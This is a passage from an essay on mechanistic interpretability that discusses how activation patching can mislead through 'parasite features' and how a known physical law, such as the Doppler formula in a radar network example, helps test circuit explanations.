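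They are right about the removal test. The whole-layer result is harder to dismiss. If the direction normally carried the signal, replacing everything in the layer should have transferred it too, unless something else in the layer cancelled it. But that test wouldn't expose the false direction in the copying network, because the real route runs through the same layer.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the misleading patch relies on a direction that is normally inactive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching an active direction can also mislead. Suppose a language model encodes a noun's gender in a direction that has no effect on the verb, while another direction determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two directions, so that patching from "man" to "woman" changes "is" to "are", as if the model had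 a rule linking gender to number. The researchers used linear maps to find such "parasite features" in real models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition.

This mistake would be easy to make with Liao and Cao's pendulum network. The network encodes the energy but apparently doesn't use it, and a search for any linear direction with the right effect could combine the energy direction with one that changes the predicted speed. Liao and Cao avoided this by taking their direction from a probe they had fitted without regard to its effect on the output.

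### What a known law makes easier

There are three kinds of reply to these problems: restricting the maps, requiring correct predictions for new interventions, and accepting explanations only up to a stated equivalence. A physical law helps with all three, though to different degrees.

The main benefit for restricting the maps is that the researcher can measure a quantity such as velocity independently. They can fit a probe to the true velocities and freeze it before editing the activations. However, the law doesn't guarantee that the network encodes velocity linearly.

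A law helps most with new interventions. XOR has only four possible inputs, but velocity can take any value, and the Doppler formula gives the correct frequency for each one. A map fitted on speeds up to 1 metre per second should still work at 1.5, where the frequency should be about 58 Hz. A map that had memorized its examples would probably fail there. The law also identifies quantities that should have no effect. If patching an encoded body height changed the predicted frequency, but changing the height in the input did not, we would probably have found a parasite feature.

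This check can miss an error when the quantity does affect the network's output. A search could combine the apparently unused velocity information outside the radar network's circuit with a direction that controls the frequency, and the combination would pass at every speed. The researcher would correctly conclude that the network uses velocity but would misidentify where in the network it does so.

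A law also reveals a network's errors, which often distinguish mechanisms better than its successes do. The Pizza algorithm gives low scores to opposite numbers, and a short Taylor expansion fails over long time steps. If an explanation of the radar network correctly predicted which reversed windows keep the wrong sign, it would be hard to arrive at by accident, because the Doppler law alone predicts no such failures.

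The third reply is to say in advance which differences between explanations don't count. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing explanations requires a fixed set of variables. If two explanations count as equivalent whenever some choice of variables makes them match, equivalence means only that they have the same outputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly treats the result of an investigation as a set of internal structures that shrinks as researchers add interventions and assumptions.

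Physics has natural variables, such as position, velocity and force, but no unique set of them. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms and make the same predictions. A researcher can still make a claim that stays true under a change of coordinates, such as one that is true of both programs B and C in the thrown-ball example.

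Disagreement between circuits may matter less when the circuits are equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often claims about circuits change when the analysis is done in different but reasonable ways. It acknowledges the objection that these changes may show only which of many identically behaving circuits the search picked. For the radar network, the claim that the frequency depends on velocity information gathered by temporal attention could hold for many such circuits, while the claim that these particular nine components are responsible might hold for only one.
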